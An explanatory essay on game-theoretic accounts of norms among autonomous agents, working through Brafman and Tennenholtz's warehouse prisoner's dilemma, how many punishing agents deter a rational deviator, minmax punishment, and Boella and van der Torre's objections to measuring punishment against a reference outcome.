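# Game-theoretic foundations for norms among autonomous agents: sanctions, punishment and compliance

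## Norms, games and agents the designer does not control

A norm is a rule about how agents ought to act, which they are able to break. An agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment it shares with others, such as a person, a robot or a trading program. If one designer builds every agent in a system, the designer can program the wanted behaviour directly and has little need for norms. This is not possible when different people build the agents for different purposes and nobody can rewrite anybody else's code. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help determine whether a rule will hold under those conditions. One works out what an agent gains by breaking the rule, and then what the other agents, or some authority over them, could do to make the agent worse off for breaking it than for following it.

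*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes a warehouse where robots obtain equipment. One designer lays out the warehouse and programs the robots that maintain it, while other designers send in their own robots. To keep the robots from getting in each other's way, the first designer announces traffic rules and a rule that a robot must return every tool it has used to its storage place. This works well until a new designer, whose bosses want better performance, programs his robot to skip the return trip. His robot saves time, but the next robot that comes for the tool can't find it and fails at its task.

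A designer who serves only his own interest is enough for this to happen, as Brafman and Tennenholtz remark. His new robot does not have to be clever. He benefits because the rules work, not because they are flawed, since he can count on every other robot to put its tools back where his own robot will look for them.

Brafman and Tennenholtz borrowed a distinction from control theory, where engineers separate the events they can bring about directly from those they cannot. The system's designer programs the behaviour of controlled agents, while somebody else builds the uncontrolled ones (the original terms are "controllable" and "uncontrollable"). In a partially controlled system, the designer influences the uncontrolled agents through the behaviour of the controlled ones. This relies on the assumption that uncontrolled agents have goals, unlike the physical processes control engineers usually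 deal with, so the designer can try to change what the agents gain or lose by pursuing them. Brafman and Tennenholtz studied uncontrolled agents that maximise expected utility and others that learn from rewards. Their treatment of norms concerns the maximisers.

### The prisoner's dilemma in the warehouse

A game consists of a set of strategies for each agent and a payoff to each agent for every joint strategy, which is a combination of one strategy per agent. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that agent. A utility maximiser is an agent that picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff, which is its average payoff over everything the other agents might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it.

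Brafman and Tennenholtz worked mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | (2, 2) | (−10, 10) |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | (10, −10) | (−5, −5) |

For the warehouse, read strategy 1 as returning the tool and strategy 2 as leaving it wherever the job ended. The numbers are illustrative.

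An efficient outcome is a combination of actions that gives the largest sum of payoffs. If both agents play 1, the sum is 4; if only one does, it is 0; and if both play 2, it is −10. So the designer will want everyone to play 1, and can make that the social law, meaning a restriction the designer places on agents' actions so that the whole system works better.

Adding up the payoffs of different agents is suspect, because a payoff of 2 may not mean the same thing for one robot as for another. Brafman and Tennenholtz call it "a dangerous practice", and their defence of it depends on their set-up. In their model, agents meet at random, repeatedly and with no fixed end, and each agent is equally likely to take either role. If they all follow the same law, each can expect an equal share of the total, so the law with the largest total is also the best one for each agent. Without that symmetry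 the defence fails, because a robot that always comes last to the shelf, for example, may do badly under a law that is efficient for the group. They list the symmetry of the model among its limitations.

The new designer is programming an agent for a population in which everybody plays 1. His agent would earn 2 per meeting by playing 1 and 10 by playing 2. If he suspects that some of the others play 2 as well, his agent would earn −10 against them by playing 1 and −5 by playing 2. Strategy 2 is better by 8 in the first case and by 5 in the second, so a utility maximiser plays 2 without needing to forecast what the partner will do.

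Every other designer can reason the same way, and if they all do, each agent gets −5. This joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can raise its own payoff by switching while the others keep their strategies. An agent that switched back to strategy 1 alone would drop from −5 to −10. It is also the only equilibrium in the table, because at least one agent gains by switching in each of the other three cells, including the one the designer wants.

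Let *d* be the share of other agents that play 2. From the payoffs in the table, an agent that keeps the law earns 2(1 − *d*) − 10*d*, or 2 − 12*d*, on average, and one that deviates from it earns 10(1 − *d*) − 5*d*, or 10 − 15*d*. With one deviator in a hundred, law-abiding agents still average 1.88 and might not notice anything wrong, while a deviator averages 9.85. With one in six, the law-abiding average falls to zero. The advantage of deviating is 8 − 3*d*, which shrinks as others join in but never falls below 5, so the decline does not correct itself.

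Repeating the game does not by itself give the newcomer a reason to obey the law either. Repeated prisoner's dilemmas can sustain cooperation when players make their later moves depend on earlier ones. But a robot that simply obeys the law plays 1 whatever happened last time, so the newcomer loses nothing later by deviating now. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose programming some of the controlled agents to respond to deviations by lowering the deviator's payoff.

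### Hard constraints and norms

A blunter remedy is to make deviation impossible. Some metro stations do this with a hard constraint, a barrier that lets nobody through without a ticket. On many railways, anyone can board, but an inspector occasionally checks tickets and fines passengers who haven't paid. The ticket rule on these trains is a norm, and the fine is a sanction, a penalty that somebody imposes on an agent after judging that its act violated a norm.

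Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre (2009), in *Ruling the Blocks World*, call the first approach regimentation and the second enforcement. They represent a system as a branching tree of states, some of which are labelled "violation". Regimentation makes the violation states unreachable. Enforcement leaves them reachable but makes it irrational for an agent to enter them. In their toy example, a robot arm can lift a block that has other blocks stacked on top of it, which the designer does not want it to do. The arm's payoff is 1 for the forbidden move and 0 for the permitted one, so it will make the forbidden move until someone changes the game. Their everyday example is a library that requires books back within three weeks, demands a penalty from late borrowers and refuses them further loans.

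In the prisoner's dilemma, a hard constraint deletes strategy 2 and leaves a single cell, with payoffs (2, 2), while a sanction keeps all four cells and changes the payoffs. Suppose an authority fines every agent that plays strategy 2 by 9 units of payoff. The deviator's 10 becomes 1 and its −5 becomes −14, so strategy 1 now gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. A fine of 7 would not be enough, since 10 − 7 is still more than 2.

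Often no barrier is available to the designer. The first designer could perhaps fit the warehouse with a door that stays shut for any robot carrying a tool, but no door will stop a robot from leaving the tool in the wrong aisle, and the designer cannot change the newcomer's program. Even when a barrier is available, it is not always the better choice, because a hard constraint allows no exceptions. Under a norm, a robot can break the rule by dropping its tool to clear the way in an emergency, probably for the better, and accept the penalty. Unlike a barrier, however, a norm requires somebody to notice violations and respond to them.

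### From social laws to norms

Early work on social laws used no inspectors. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a project to fill a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. They saw problems with two extreme ways of keeping the robots apart. Having a single programmer write the code for all of them was unrealistic and would mean reprogramming every robot whenever one was added or removed. Letting the robots resolve each conflict as it arose, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller, risked constant negotiation or an overloaded controller. A rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path prevents all head-on collisions without a single programmer, negotiation or a central controller.

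They worked the idea out on a square grid. In the simplest version, the robots cannot sense each other, and the law keeps them all moving along one fixed loop through every position. No robot catches up with the one ahead, so there are no collisions, but detours can be long. On a ten by ten grid, a robot whose destination is one step behind it has to travel 99 steps. If robots can sense others one position away, a better law is possible. It lays a coarser grid of one-way roads over the original, where the first robot to reach a junction goes first, and leaves robots enough freedom to plan routes close to the shortest. Finding good laws automatically is NP-complete in their general model, which means no known method solves every case quickly, but they also identified conditions that make the problem tractable.

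As Shoham and Tennenholtz state, all of these guarantees assume that every programmer obeys the law. A single robot that stops on the loop is enough to break them, because the robot behind cannot see it.

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, addressed this weakness. He wrote that the theory had assumed obedience, and that when each agent has a different designer, some laws might be irrational to follow. He proposed looking for stable social laws, under which no agent can guarantee itself a higher payoff by breaking the law while the other agent obeys it. (Agents judge a strategy by its worst case instead of its average, and all the strategies the law permits must guarantee the same payoff.) A stable law needs no enforcement, but the idea helps little for the game in the table above. The law "both play 1" guarantees each agent 2, but it is unstable because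 an agent that breaks it while the other obeys gets 10. The law "both play 2" is stable but guarantees only −5, and no stable law for this game guarantees both agents more. Picking the right restriction is therefore not enough in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs themselves have to change, and Brafman and Tennenholtz had set out to change them two years earlier.

Guido Boella and Leonardo Lesmo later included the authority in the model, treating a norm as a game between the agent subject to it and a second agent that monitors compliance and can apply sanctions. *Enforceable Social Laws* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) then added a control system to Tennenholtz's problem. It separated the choice of a law from the choice of the system that enforces it, and considered both sanctions and monitoring by a system that cannot observe everything.

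### What a game-theoretic account of norms has to deliver

Boella and van der Torre also asked what such an account must achieve to count as a foundation for norms. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2007) explains the basic ideas of their approach and leaves the detailed developments to other publications. They regard a norm as a mechanism for obtaining the behaviour a system's designer wants, and they set four requirements.

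1. The norm influences behaviour in normal circumstances.
2. Agents can violate it.
3. It works for several types of agent.
4. It is no broader and no harsher than it needs to be.

The first requirement is weaker than it may look because it includes the word "normal". A norm that gives way in an emergency can still meet it, but a notice about tools that no robot's program takes into account does not.

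The second requirement rules out the metro barrier and any model that represents a norm by deleting the forbidden strategies, which is how Tennenholtz formally defines a social law. It does not require that violations ever happen. Brafman and Tennenholtz expect none if the designer has chosen the threat well, but their model still meets the requirement because strategy 2 remains available.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's model is narrow on the third requirement because it assumes that every uncontrolled agent is an expected utility maximiser. Boella and van der Torre want a norm to work on agents that have made its aim their own, agents that respect norms wherever they can, and selfish agents that obey only because of the sanction. A designer who opens a warehouse to outside agents doesn't know which of these will come in. It is sensible to plan for expected utility maximisers, but the assumption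 leaves open how the threat of punishment would affect a robot that would have returned the tool anyway.

The fourth requirement concerns breadth and harshness, and the table helps with neither. A law against all movement would prevent every collision in the warehouse, but Shoham and Tennenholtz note that it goes too far, since no robot would reach its destination. A fine of 9 and a fine of 9,000 deter a utility maximiser equally well, and it never pays either, so nothing in the game favours the smaller fine. The smaller fine is preferable because robots can also break the law by accident. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume, for ease of exposition, that accidental failures such as crashes cannot occur, but in a working warehouse a robot will sooner or later break down in the aisle with a tool still in its gripper. Under the larger fine, its owner would have to pay 9,000 for that accident.

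## How built-in punishing agents make a rational newcomer comply

The warehouse has no one to collect fines, and the first designer has no authority over the new robot, but he controls a number of robots that it will keep meeting. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose programming some of these to punish violations. If he does this well, the new robot's designer will work out the payoffs and find that the robot no longer gains by skipping the return trip.

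### The population and the threat

In the model, *n* agents repeatedly meet in random pairs, with every pair equally likely. They again play the warehouse prisoner's dilemma, and the social law requires every agent to return its tool (strategy 1), which gives each a payoff of 2.

The population contains *p* punishing agents, which belong to the designer. They return their tools until they see a violation or receive a report of one. Another *c* agents conform, returning their tools whatever others do. The remaining *m* agents deviate. A newcomer built to maximise expected utility will conform or deviate, whichever yields more.

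When a punishing agent learns of a violation, it switches to strategy 2 and keeps playing it. In the warehouse, a robot known for leaving tools about would go to the shelf for a drill and find it missing, because the punishing robot that used it last had left it somewhere else. In the calculations below, punishing agents play strategy 2 only against deviating agents. If they played it against everybody, the conforming agents would get −10 for obeying the law.

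The punishing policy is hardwired, so nobody can switch it off once a violation has happened, and it is common knowledge: every designer knows about it, and knows that the others know. Both conditions matter to the newcomer's designer. If he had never heard of the policy, he would still program his robot to deviate. If he thought the first designer might relent, he would discount the threat, and whether a real designer could tie his own hands like this is a question of credibility that the model sets aside. When he knows the policy and takes it as fixed, he can calculate what deviation will bring before his robot enters the warehouse. If the threat is large enough, he programs the robot to comply, and the punishing agents never have to punish anyone. (A robot that learned only from its own rewards would have to suffer the punishment first, which is one reason why Brafman and Tennenholtz treat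 learners separately.)

The threat of punishment deters a robot only before it first deviates. After that, the punishing agents always play strategy 2 against it, and it would do worse by returning to the law. With strategy 1 it would get −10 instead of −5 from each punishing agent, and 2 instead of 10 from each conforming one. A policy of forgiving robots that return to the law would give a past offender some reason to do so, but Brafman and Tennenholtz don't need one because they expect no offenders.

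### Finding the harshest response

In the prisoner's dilemma, strategy 2 is clearly the one that punishes a deviating agent. The right strategy may be less obvious in a game with dozens of them, so the designer needs a general method for finding the one that minimizes the highest expected payoff the deviating agent can get.

Brafman and Tennenholtz find it by constructing what they call the projected game from the original. Both players have the same strategies as before, but the punishing agent's payoff is now the negative of the deviating agent's. This makes it a zero-sum game, in which the two payoffs always add up to zero. For the prisoner's dilemma, the punishing agent's payoffs in the projected game are as follows.

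| | Deviating agent plays 1 | Deviating agent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Punishing agent plays 1** | −2 | −10 |
| **Punishing agent plays 2** | 10 | 5 |

The punishing agent tries to maximize the number in the projected game, and the deviating agent, whose payoff is the negative of that number, tries to minimize it. If the punishing agent plays 1, the deviating agent can bring the number down to −10 and receive 10. If the punishing agent plays 2, the deviating agent can bring the number down only to 5, so it receives at most −5. Both agents playing 2 is the Nash equilibrium, because switching alone would reduce the punishing agent's payoff from 5 to −10 and the deviating agent's from −5 to −10.

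Theorem 1 in Brafman and Tennenholtz extends this to any two-player game. A punishing agent that plays its equilibrium strategy from the projected game holds the deviating agent to the lowest payoff the punisher can guarantee.

To prove this, suppose the punishing agent plays its equilibrium strategy. By the definition of an equilibrium, the deviating agent cannot gain by switching from its own equilibrium strategy, so its equilibrium payoff is the most it can get. Now suppose the punishing agent tries another strategy to do more harm. If the deviating agent keeps its equilibrium strategy, the punishing agent's payoff in the projected game cannot rise, again by definition. Since the payoffs add up to zero, the deviating agent's payoff cannot fall, so the other strategy does it no more harm.

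In some games the two players have different roles. For example, one robot reaches a junction from the left and the other from the right. The punishing agent may have either role, so the designer solves one projected game for each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two projected games are identical.

The strategy that the theorem picks out is called a minmax strategy. *Minmax and Maxmin* (2007), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, defines it as the strategy that minimises the other player's best-case payoff, and gives punishment as the reason for playing it. The slides also state John von Neumann's 1928 theorem that, in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the lowest payoff to which one player can hold the other equals the highest payoff that the other can guarantee itself.

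Von Neumann's theorem limits what punishment can achieve. If an agent can secure, whatever the others do, at least as much as it gets under the law, then no number of punishing agents will deter it from deviating. The newcomer in the warehouse can secure only −5, compared with the 2 it gets under the law, so punishment can leave it worse off than complying would. But suppose it needed only one tool and kept it. The other robots could no longer affect its work, so the designer could not threaten it with punishment.

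Sometimes the harshest strategy has to be random. The UBC slides use the example of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The same game could be played in the warehouse with two exits. The deviating robot gets 1 if it picks the exit that the punishing robot is not blocking and −1 if it picks the other. If the punishing robot always blocked the left exit, the deviating robot would always leave by the right and get 1. The punishing robot can hold it to an average of 0 by choosing which exit to block at random, with equal odds.

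Publishing the policy does not help the deviating agent, even though it can then choose its reply knowing the policy. In zero-sum games it makes no difference which player commits first, as Nisarg Shah observes in lecture slides on von Neumann's theorem. The designer of the robots at the exits can therefore announce that they choose each exit with equal odds, as long as the next choice stays secret.

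The calculation is also practical for large games. *Zero-Sum Games*, a textbook chapter, sets the problem up as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Its solution is the set of probabilities for playing each strategy that gives the punishing agent the highest average payoff against the most damaging reply. Working out a punishment can therefore be much easier than finding a good social law, which was NP-complete in Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model.

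### How many punishing agents are enough

Theorem 1 covers a single meeting with a punishing agent, but the newcomer will also meet conforming agents. Deviating gains the newcomer 8 against a conforming agent (10 instead of 2) and loses it 7 against a punishing agent that knows about the violation (−5 instead of 2).

Let *x* be the share of punishing agents among those the newcomer may meet, and suppose the rest conform. The newcomer's average gain from deviating is 8(1 − *x*) − 7*x*, or 8 − 15*x*. This is negative only if *x* is greater than 8/15, or about 53.3 per cent. Brafman and Tennenholtz express the same threshold as the ratio of punishing to conforming agents, *p*/*c*, which must be greater than 8/7.

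Corollary 1 gives the condition for any two-player game. A punishing strategy exists, meaning one that makes deviation worse than compliance, if and only if

[(*n* − 1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)] × (*b* + *b*′) − [*p*/(*n* − 1)] × (*v* + *v*′) < *e* + *e*′.

The symbols have the following meanings. The last column gives their values in the prisoner's dilemma with a population of 101.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
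|---|---|---|
| *n* | number of agents, including the newcomer | 101 |
| *p* | number of punishing agents | the designer's choice |
| *b*, *b*′ | highest payoff an agent can get in each of the two roles while its partner obeys the law | 10, 10 |
| *v*, *v*′ | punishing agent's equilibrium payoff in the projected game for each role | 5, 5 |
| *e*, *e*′ | payoff in each role when both agents obey the law | 2, 2 |

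To derive the condition, Brafman and Tennenholtz take the best case for a deviating agent, in which every agent that does not punish conforms. Of the *n* − 1 others it can meet, a fraction *p*/(*n* − 1) punish and (*n* − 1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1) conform. The agent is equally likely to be in either role, so it averages (*b* + *b*′)/2 against a conforming agent. Against a punishing agent it averages −(*v* + *v*′)/2, because the game is zero-sum and *v* and *v*′ are the punishing agent's payoffs. Weighting these averages by the fractions gives the expected payoff from deviating. The agent does worse by deviating if this is less than (*e* + *e*′)/2, the average payoff under the law. Doubling both sides of this inequality gives the corollary.

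With the numbers from the table, the condition becomes 20(100 − *p*)/100 − 10*p*/100 < 4, which simplifies to 20 − 0.3*p* < 4, so *p* must be greater than 53⅓. With 54 punishing agents, a deviating newcomer can expect 0.46 × 10 − 0.54 × 5, or 1.9 per meeting, less than the 2 it would get by complying. With 53 it can expect 2.05, so a utility maximiser deviates.

The designer has to supply enough punishing agents to make up more than half of those a newcomer will meet, which is a lot for a system that is supposed to be only partially under the designer's control. The number required also grows with the population, because compliance depends on the share of agents that punish. If 60 of the 100 robots in the warehouse punish, that is comfortably enough. But if other designers then send in 13 robots that obey the law but punish nobody, the next newcomer will meet 113 robots, of which 53.1 per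 cent punish. It will again do better by deviating, because there are more robots to exploit.

The designer could make all of his own robots punishing agents, but Brafman and Tennenholtz would like as few of these as possible because they are harder to program. Besides following the law, as a conforming robot does, a punishing robot has to detect violations and change its behaviour when one occurs, which amounts to a second, more complicated social law.

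Fewer punishing robots are needed if each of them does more harm. If deviating gains *G* against a conforming agent and loses *L* against a punishing one, the punishing share must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). Suppose the punishing robots could hold a deviating robot to a payoff of −30 instead of −5. The loss would be 32, and the required share would drop from 8/15 to 8/40, so 21 punishing robots in 100 would be enough. But punishing robots can use only the strategies that the game contains, and in the warehouse none of these pushes the newcomer below −5 if it replies sensibly. Reducing *G* would also lower the required share, and some games allow this because they have several efficient outcomes, some of which are less tempting to deviate from than others.

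The fine of 9 considered earlier applied to violations in every meeting, so any fine above 8 was enough to deter them. But punishing agents can affect the newcomer only when it meets them, so the losses they impose must offset everything it gains from violations in other meetings.

### What the threshold rests on

These figures hold only if the punishing agents find out about violations, either by watching or from reports, as Brafman and Tennenholtz assume they do. Boella and van der Torre later considered control systems that cannot observe everything.

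Even with perfect detection, a newcomer's first violation goes unpunished at the time. Its partner is still playing 1, whether or not it is a punishing agent, so the newcomer collects 10, which is 8 more than it would get by complying. Brafman and Tennenholtz leave this gain out of the corollary. That is reasonable in an infinite game, where a single gain of 8 doesn't change the average payoff. But a real robot will visit the warehouse a limited number of times, so the number of punishing agents matters much more than the threshold suggests. The table below shows how many further meetings it takes to cancel the gain from the first violation if every punishing agent learns of it immediately.

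| Punishing agents among 100 others | Deviating agent's average payoff | Average loss compared with complying | Meetings needed to cancel a gain of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2.05 | none | never |
| 54 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 80 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 75 | −1.25 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 100 | −5.00 | 7.00 | 2 |

With 54 punishing agents, it takes 80 meetings for complying to become the better choice, so the designer of a robot that will have only 50 more meetings should still program it to deviate. With 60 punishing agents, it takes only 8. A system designer who expects newcomers to stay briefly would therefore do well to set the number of punishing agents well above the threshold.

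Brafman and Tennenholtz also assume that when two deviating agents meet, they gain nothing on average compared with what the law would have given them. The definition of an efficient outcome supports this, because no pair's payoffs can total more than 4. If both keep playing action 2, they do much worse and get −5 each.

A complying newcomer can count on a payoff of 2 only if everyone else obeys the law. Suppose its 100 possible partners consist of 54 punishing agents, 26 conforming agents and 20 that already deviate. If the deviating agents play 2 against everyone, the newcomer can expect −0.4 by complying and −1.1 by deviating, so it still complies. Suppose instead that deviating agents recognise one another and play 1 among themselves, getting 2 each. A newcomer that joins them can expect 0.3, so it does better by deviating. Each deviator would prefer a warehouse in which everyone complied,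 but none gains by returning to compliance alone. So 54 punishing agents are enough to keep a population law-abiding, but they may not be enough to restore order once a group of deviators has formed. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that they treat deviating agents as "loners" and not as a team.

The designer also has to know the newcomer's payoffs, since both the projected game and the corollary depend on them. Deviation might be worth 12 to the newcomer instead of 10, perhaps because its owner is in a greater hurry. The gain against a conforming agent is then 10, the required share rises to 10/17, and the designer needs 59 punishing agents out of 100. If he has installed only 54, a deviating newcomer can expect 2.82 per meeting, and the threat of punishment fails to deter it. Because the designer would have to guess the payoffs of robots that others have not yet built, it seems wise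 to choose a high estimate of what they gain by deviating.

The threshold applies to agents that maximise expected utility. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that even rational agents may decide differently, for example by considering the worst case, as the agents do in Tennenholtz's work on stable laws. If all the others obey the law, a worst-case agent is sure of 2 by complying, but risks −5 by deviating if the population contains even one punishing agent. One punishing agent is therefore enough to deter it, whereas deterring an expected-utility maximiser in the same warehouse takes 54.

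### Offering rewards instead

A designer who controls too few agents might consider paying for good behaviour. Like a threat, a promise of payment can sometimes work without costing anything. *K-Implementation* (2011) describes two agents that each choose between two service providers, *f* and *s*. An agent that has a provider to itself gets 6 from *f* or 4 from *s*. If both choose the same provider, each gets 3 from *f* or 2 from *s*. A reliable outsider who wants them to use different providers promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose *f*, and agent 2 the same payment if both choose *s*.

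Agent 1 now does better with *f* whatever agent 2 chooses, since it gets 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 chooses *f*, and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 chooses *s*. Agent 2 likewise does better with *s* whatever agent 1 chooses (4 instead of 3, or 12 instead of 6). They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

The same method does not work in the warehouse. Using different providers was already an equilibrium, so the promises only had to rule out the alternatives. When both robots return their tools, however, each could gain 8 by deviating. The outsider would therefore have to pay each robot at least 8 every time both returned their tools, a total of at least 16 per meeting. The robots together gain only 14 by both returning their tools rather than both leaving them about, so the outsider would pay more than the law is worth to them. A threat of punishment that deters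 everyone never has to be carried out, although the designer still has to build the punishing agents.

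## Punishment as a utility difference, and the choice of the reference outcome

If everyone obeys the warehouse law, a newcomer gets a payoff of 2. Breaking the law raises that payoff by 8 against a conforming agent and lowers it by 7 against a punishing agent that knows about the violation. Brafman and Tennenholtz generalise this comparison into a definition of punishment that applies to any game once someone chooses a reference outcome. That choice determines which agents count as punished and by how much, but the game does not specify which outcome to use.

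### Punishment and benefit

The definition compares the reference outcome *s*, a joint strategy that the designer fixes in advance, with *s*′, the joint strategy that the agents actually play. Agent *i* gets a payoff of *p*ᵢ(*s*) from the first and *p*ᵢ(*s*′) from the second.

- If *p*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *p*ᵢ(*s*′), agent *i*'s punishment with respect to *s* is *p*ᵢ(*s*) − *p*ᵢ(*s*′).
- Otherwise, its benefit with respect to *s* is *p*ᵢ(*s*′) − *p*ᵢ(*s*).

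If mutual obedience is the reference outcome, the newcomer's punishment is the 7 it loses against a punishing agent, and its benefit is the 8 it gains against a conforming agent.

The definition involves only an agent and two outcomes, so it does not depend on whether the agent broke a rule, who lowered its payoff, or why. In their discussion of social laws, Brafman and Tennenholtz always use as the reference an efficient outcome that the designer has chosen.

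This is enough for the designer's own problem. He has already chosen a law, so he knows what the newcomer gets by obeying, and he only wants to find out whether the newcomer would get less by deviating. He never has to decide whether a particular loss was a punishment.

### Using punishment to define an obligation

Boella and van der Torre require more of the definition because they want to know whether punishing agents can provide a foundation for norms. They write *O*ᵢ(*α*, *p*) for the obligation of agent *i* to do *α*, where *p* is the punishment for not doing it. Here *p* is an amount of payoff, not the number of punishing agents. For the newcomer, *α* is returning its tools, and *p* is 7 over only its meetings with punishing agents, but 0.1 when averaged over all its meetings in a warehouse where 54 of the 100 other agents punish.

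Boella and van der Torre raise two objections to this account. First, somebody has to choose the reference outcome before anyone can say how large a punishment is, or whether there is one. Second, nobody can tell from the game whether the obligation holds, because that depends on how the controlled agents behave. (Boella and van der Torre write *s*′ for the reference outcome, whereas in the definition *s* is the reference and *s*′ is what occurs. Mixing the two notations makes every punishment look like a benefit.)

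Whether a newcomer has a reason to obey depends on how the other robots behave, which the payoff table does not show. For example, two warehouses have the same payoff table, but in the first, 54 of the 100 other robots punish, while in the second, all 100 return their tools whatever happens. A newcomer that deviates averages 1.9 in the first warehouse and 10 in the second, so it has a reason to obey only in the first.

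This does not seem fatal, since one cannot work out a country's law from a list of what its citizens want and can do, either. But it does mean that a complete description of the model has to include the programs of the controlled agents as well as the payoff table.

### Losses where no norm was broken

Having to choose a reference outcome causes more trouble, as several cases show. Brafman and Tennenholtz do not work through these cases, so the figures below come from applying their definition to their payoff tables.

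Suppose a conforming robot meets a deviating one and gets −10. If the reference outcome is mutual obedience, which has a utility of 2, the conforming robot's punishment is 2 − (−10) = 12, although it has broken no rule. When the deviating robot later meets a punishing agent, both get −5, so each has a punishment of 7. The victim therefore suffers a larger punishment than the offender, and the punishing agent is punished although it did what its designer programmed it to do.

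In ordinary language, the conforming robot was a victim, the deviating robot was punished, and the punishing agent took a loss to enforce the norm. The definition cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on the size of the loss.

Using mutual obedience as the reference outcome also means counting some losses as punishment when there is no norm. Before the designer announced any rules, two utility-maximising robots would both have left their tools lying about, and each would have got −5. Measured from mutual obedience, each would have suffered a punishment of 7, even though neither had a rule to break or was trying to enforce one.

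A measure of punishment for norms should at least show no punishment when no agent breaks a norm. A stricter condition is that an agent that breaks no norm suffers no punishment, whatever the others do. The lawless warehouse example violates the first condition, and the exploited robot example violates the stricter one.

### When several outcomes are efficient

A game can have more than one efficient outcome, so requiring the reference outcome to be efficient does not always determine it. Brafman and Tennenholtz give a second version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents get a payoff of 0 if they both play strategy 1.

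| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | (0, 0) | (−10, 10) |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | (10, −10) | (−5, −5) |

The payoffs add up to 0 in every cell except (2,2), where each agent gets −5, so the other three outcomes, (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1), are efficient (agent 1's strategy is written first). Relative to (1,1), each agent has a punishment of 5 at (2,2). Relative to (2,1), agent 1 has a punishment of 15, because it would have got 10, and agent 2 has a benefit of 5, because it would have got −10. Whether agent 2 is punished or rewarded therefore depends on which efficient outcome is used as the reference.

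The choice of reference outcome shifts the loss from one agent to the other but does not change the total. If a benefit counts as a negative punishment, the two agents together lose 10 in either case, because all efficient outcomes have the same total utility. Agents in Brafman and Tennenholtz's model take both roles equally often, so their average punishment is 5 whichever efficient outcome the designer picks. The choice therefore matters less than the example suggests, but only for averages over many meetings and only in a population where agents rotate roles.

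Under a law that prescribes (2,1), averaging over the two roles hides a large difference between them. Suppose the law lets the robot in the first role leave its tool where it likes but requires the robot in the second role to return its own. The second robot gets −10 if it obeys and −5 if it deviates, and no punishing agent can push it below −5. Deviating is therefore always better in that role, and an offender that meets a punishing agent still gains 5 relative to obeying the law. The threat works because the robot will take the first role in half of its meetings, where a punishing agent can reduce its payoff from 10 to −5.

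Together, the two roles make this law much easier to enforce than the one that prescribes (1,1). Under the condition in Corollary 1, the smallest sufficient share of punishing agents depends on an agent's payoff from deviating when its partners obey.

| Law | Average payoff under the law | Deviating against a conforming agent | Deviating against a punishing agent | Share of punishing agents needed |
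|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | 10 | −5 | more than 2/3 |
| (2,1) | 0 | 2.5 | −5 | more than 1/3 |

The 2.5 is the average of the 10 the agent gets in the first role, where it is already doing what the law allows, and the −5 it gets in the second. Among 100 other robots, the designer would need 67 punishing agents to support the (1,1) law and 34 to support the (2,1) law. Brafman and Tennenholtz accordingly recommend the efficient outcome that leaves the least to gain by cheating. This is sensible engineering, but it means the designer chooses the reference outcome for how much enforcement it requires, which has little to do with what any particular robot could reasonably expect from a meeting.

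### Efficiency depends on the units

In the original table, where mutual obedience gives each agent 2, only one outcome is efficient, but the result still depends on how each designer measures utility. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same positive number does not change its choices, because it scales every option equally. Suppose agent 1's designer uses a scale on which every payoff is three times as large.

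| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | (6, 2) | (−30, 10) |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | (30, −10) | (−15, −5) |

The utilities now add up to 8 under mutual obedience and to 20 when agent 1 exploits agent 2, which is the only efficient outcome. Relative to that outcome, when both robots return their tools, agent 1 receives a punishment of 24 and agent 2 a benefit of 12, even though neither robot's behaviour has changed. Any factor above 1.5, not just 3, is enough to make this exploitation efficient.

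Brafman and Tennenholtz's defence of adding payoffs requires a symmetric population, so it does not help a designer whose newcomers come from different companies that each score success in their own way. The designer could agree with them on a common unit, such as minutes of lost work, but that would be a further decision made outside the game.

### Other outcomes to count from

If the efficient outcome is an unreliable reference, one could instead measure losses from the equilibrium that the agents would reach without the norm. In the original table, both agents play strategy 2 in that equilibrium and get −5 each. The lawless warehouse is then no longer a problem, because its robots get −5 and so have lost nothing. But a punishing agent that plays 2 against a deviating agent also inflicts no loss, because the deviating agent gets the same −5 it would have got without the law. On this view,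 obedience earns an agent a benefit of 7, and the punishing agents only withhold that benefit from those that deviate.

That is a coherent way to describe the policy, and some people may prefer it, but it does not work for every law. Under the (2,1) law in the second version of the game, an obedient robot in the second role gets −10, compared with −5 at the equilibrium without a law, so it suffers a punishment of 5 even though everybody obeys. A game may also have more than one equilibrium. In the example of the two service providers, an agent gets 6 in one equilibrium and 4 in the other, so somebody would again have to choose between them.

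An agent's guaranteed minimum, the highest payoff it can secure whatever the others do, is a poor reference point for measuring punishment, although it can be calculated from the game alone. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the harshest possible policy in a two-player game holds a sensible opponent to exactly this payoff, so that policy would always count as a punishment of 0.

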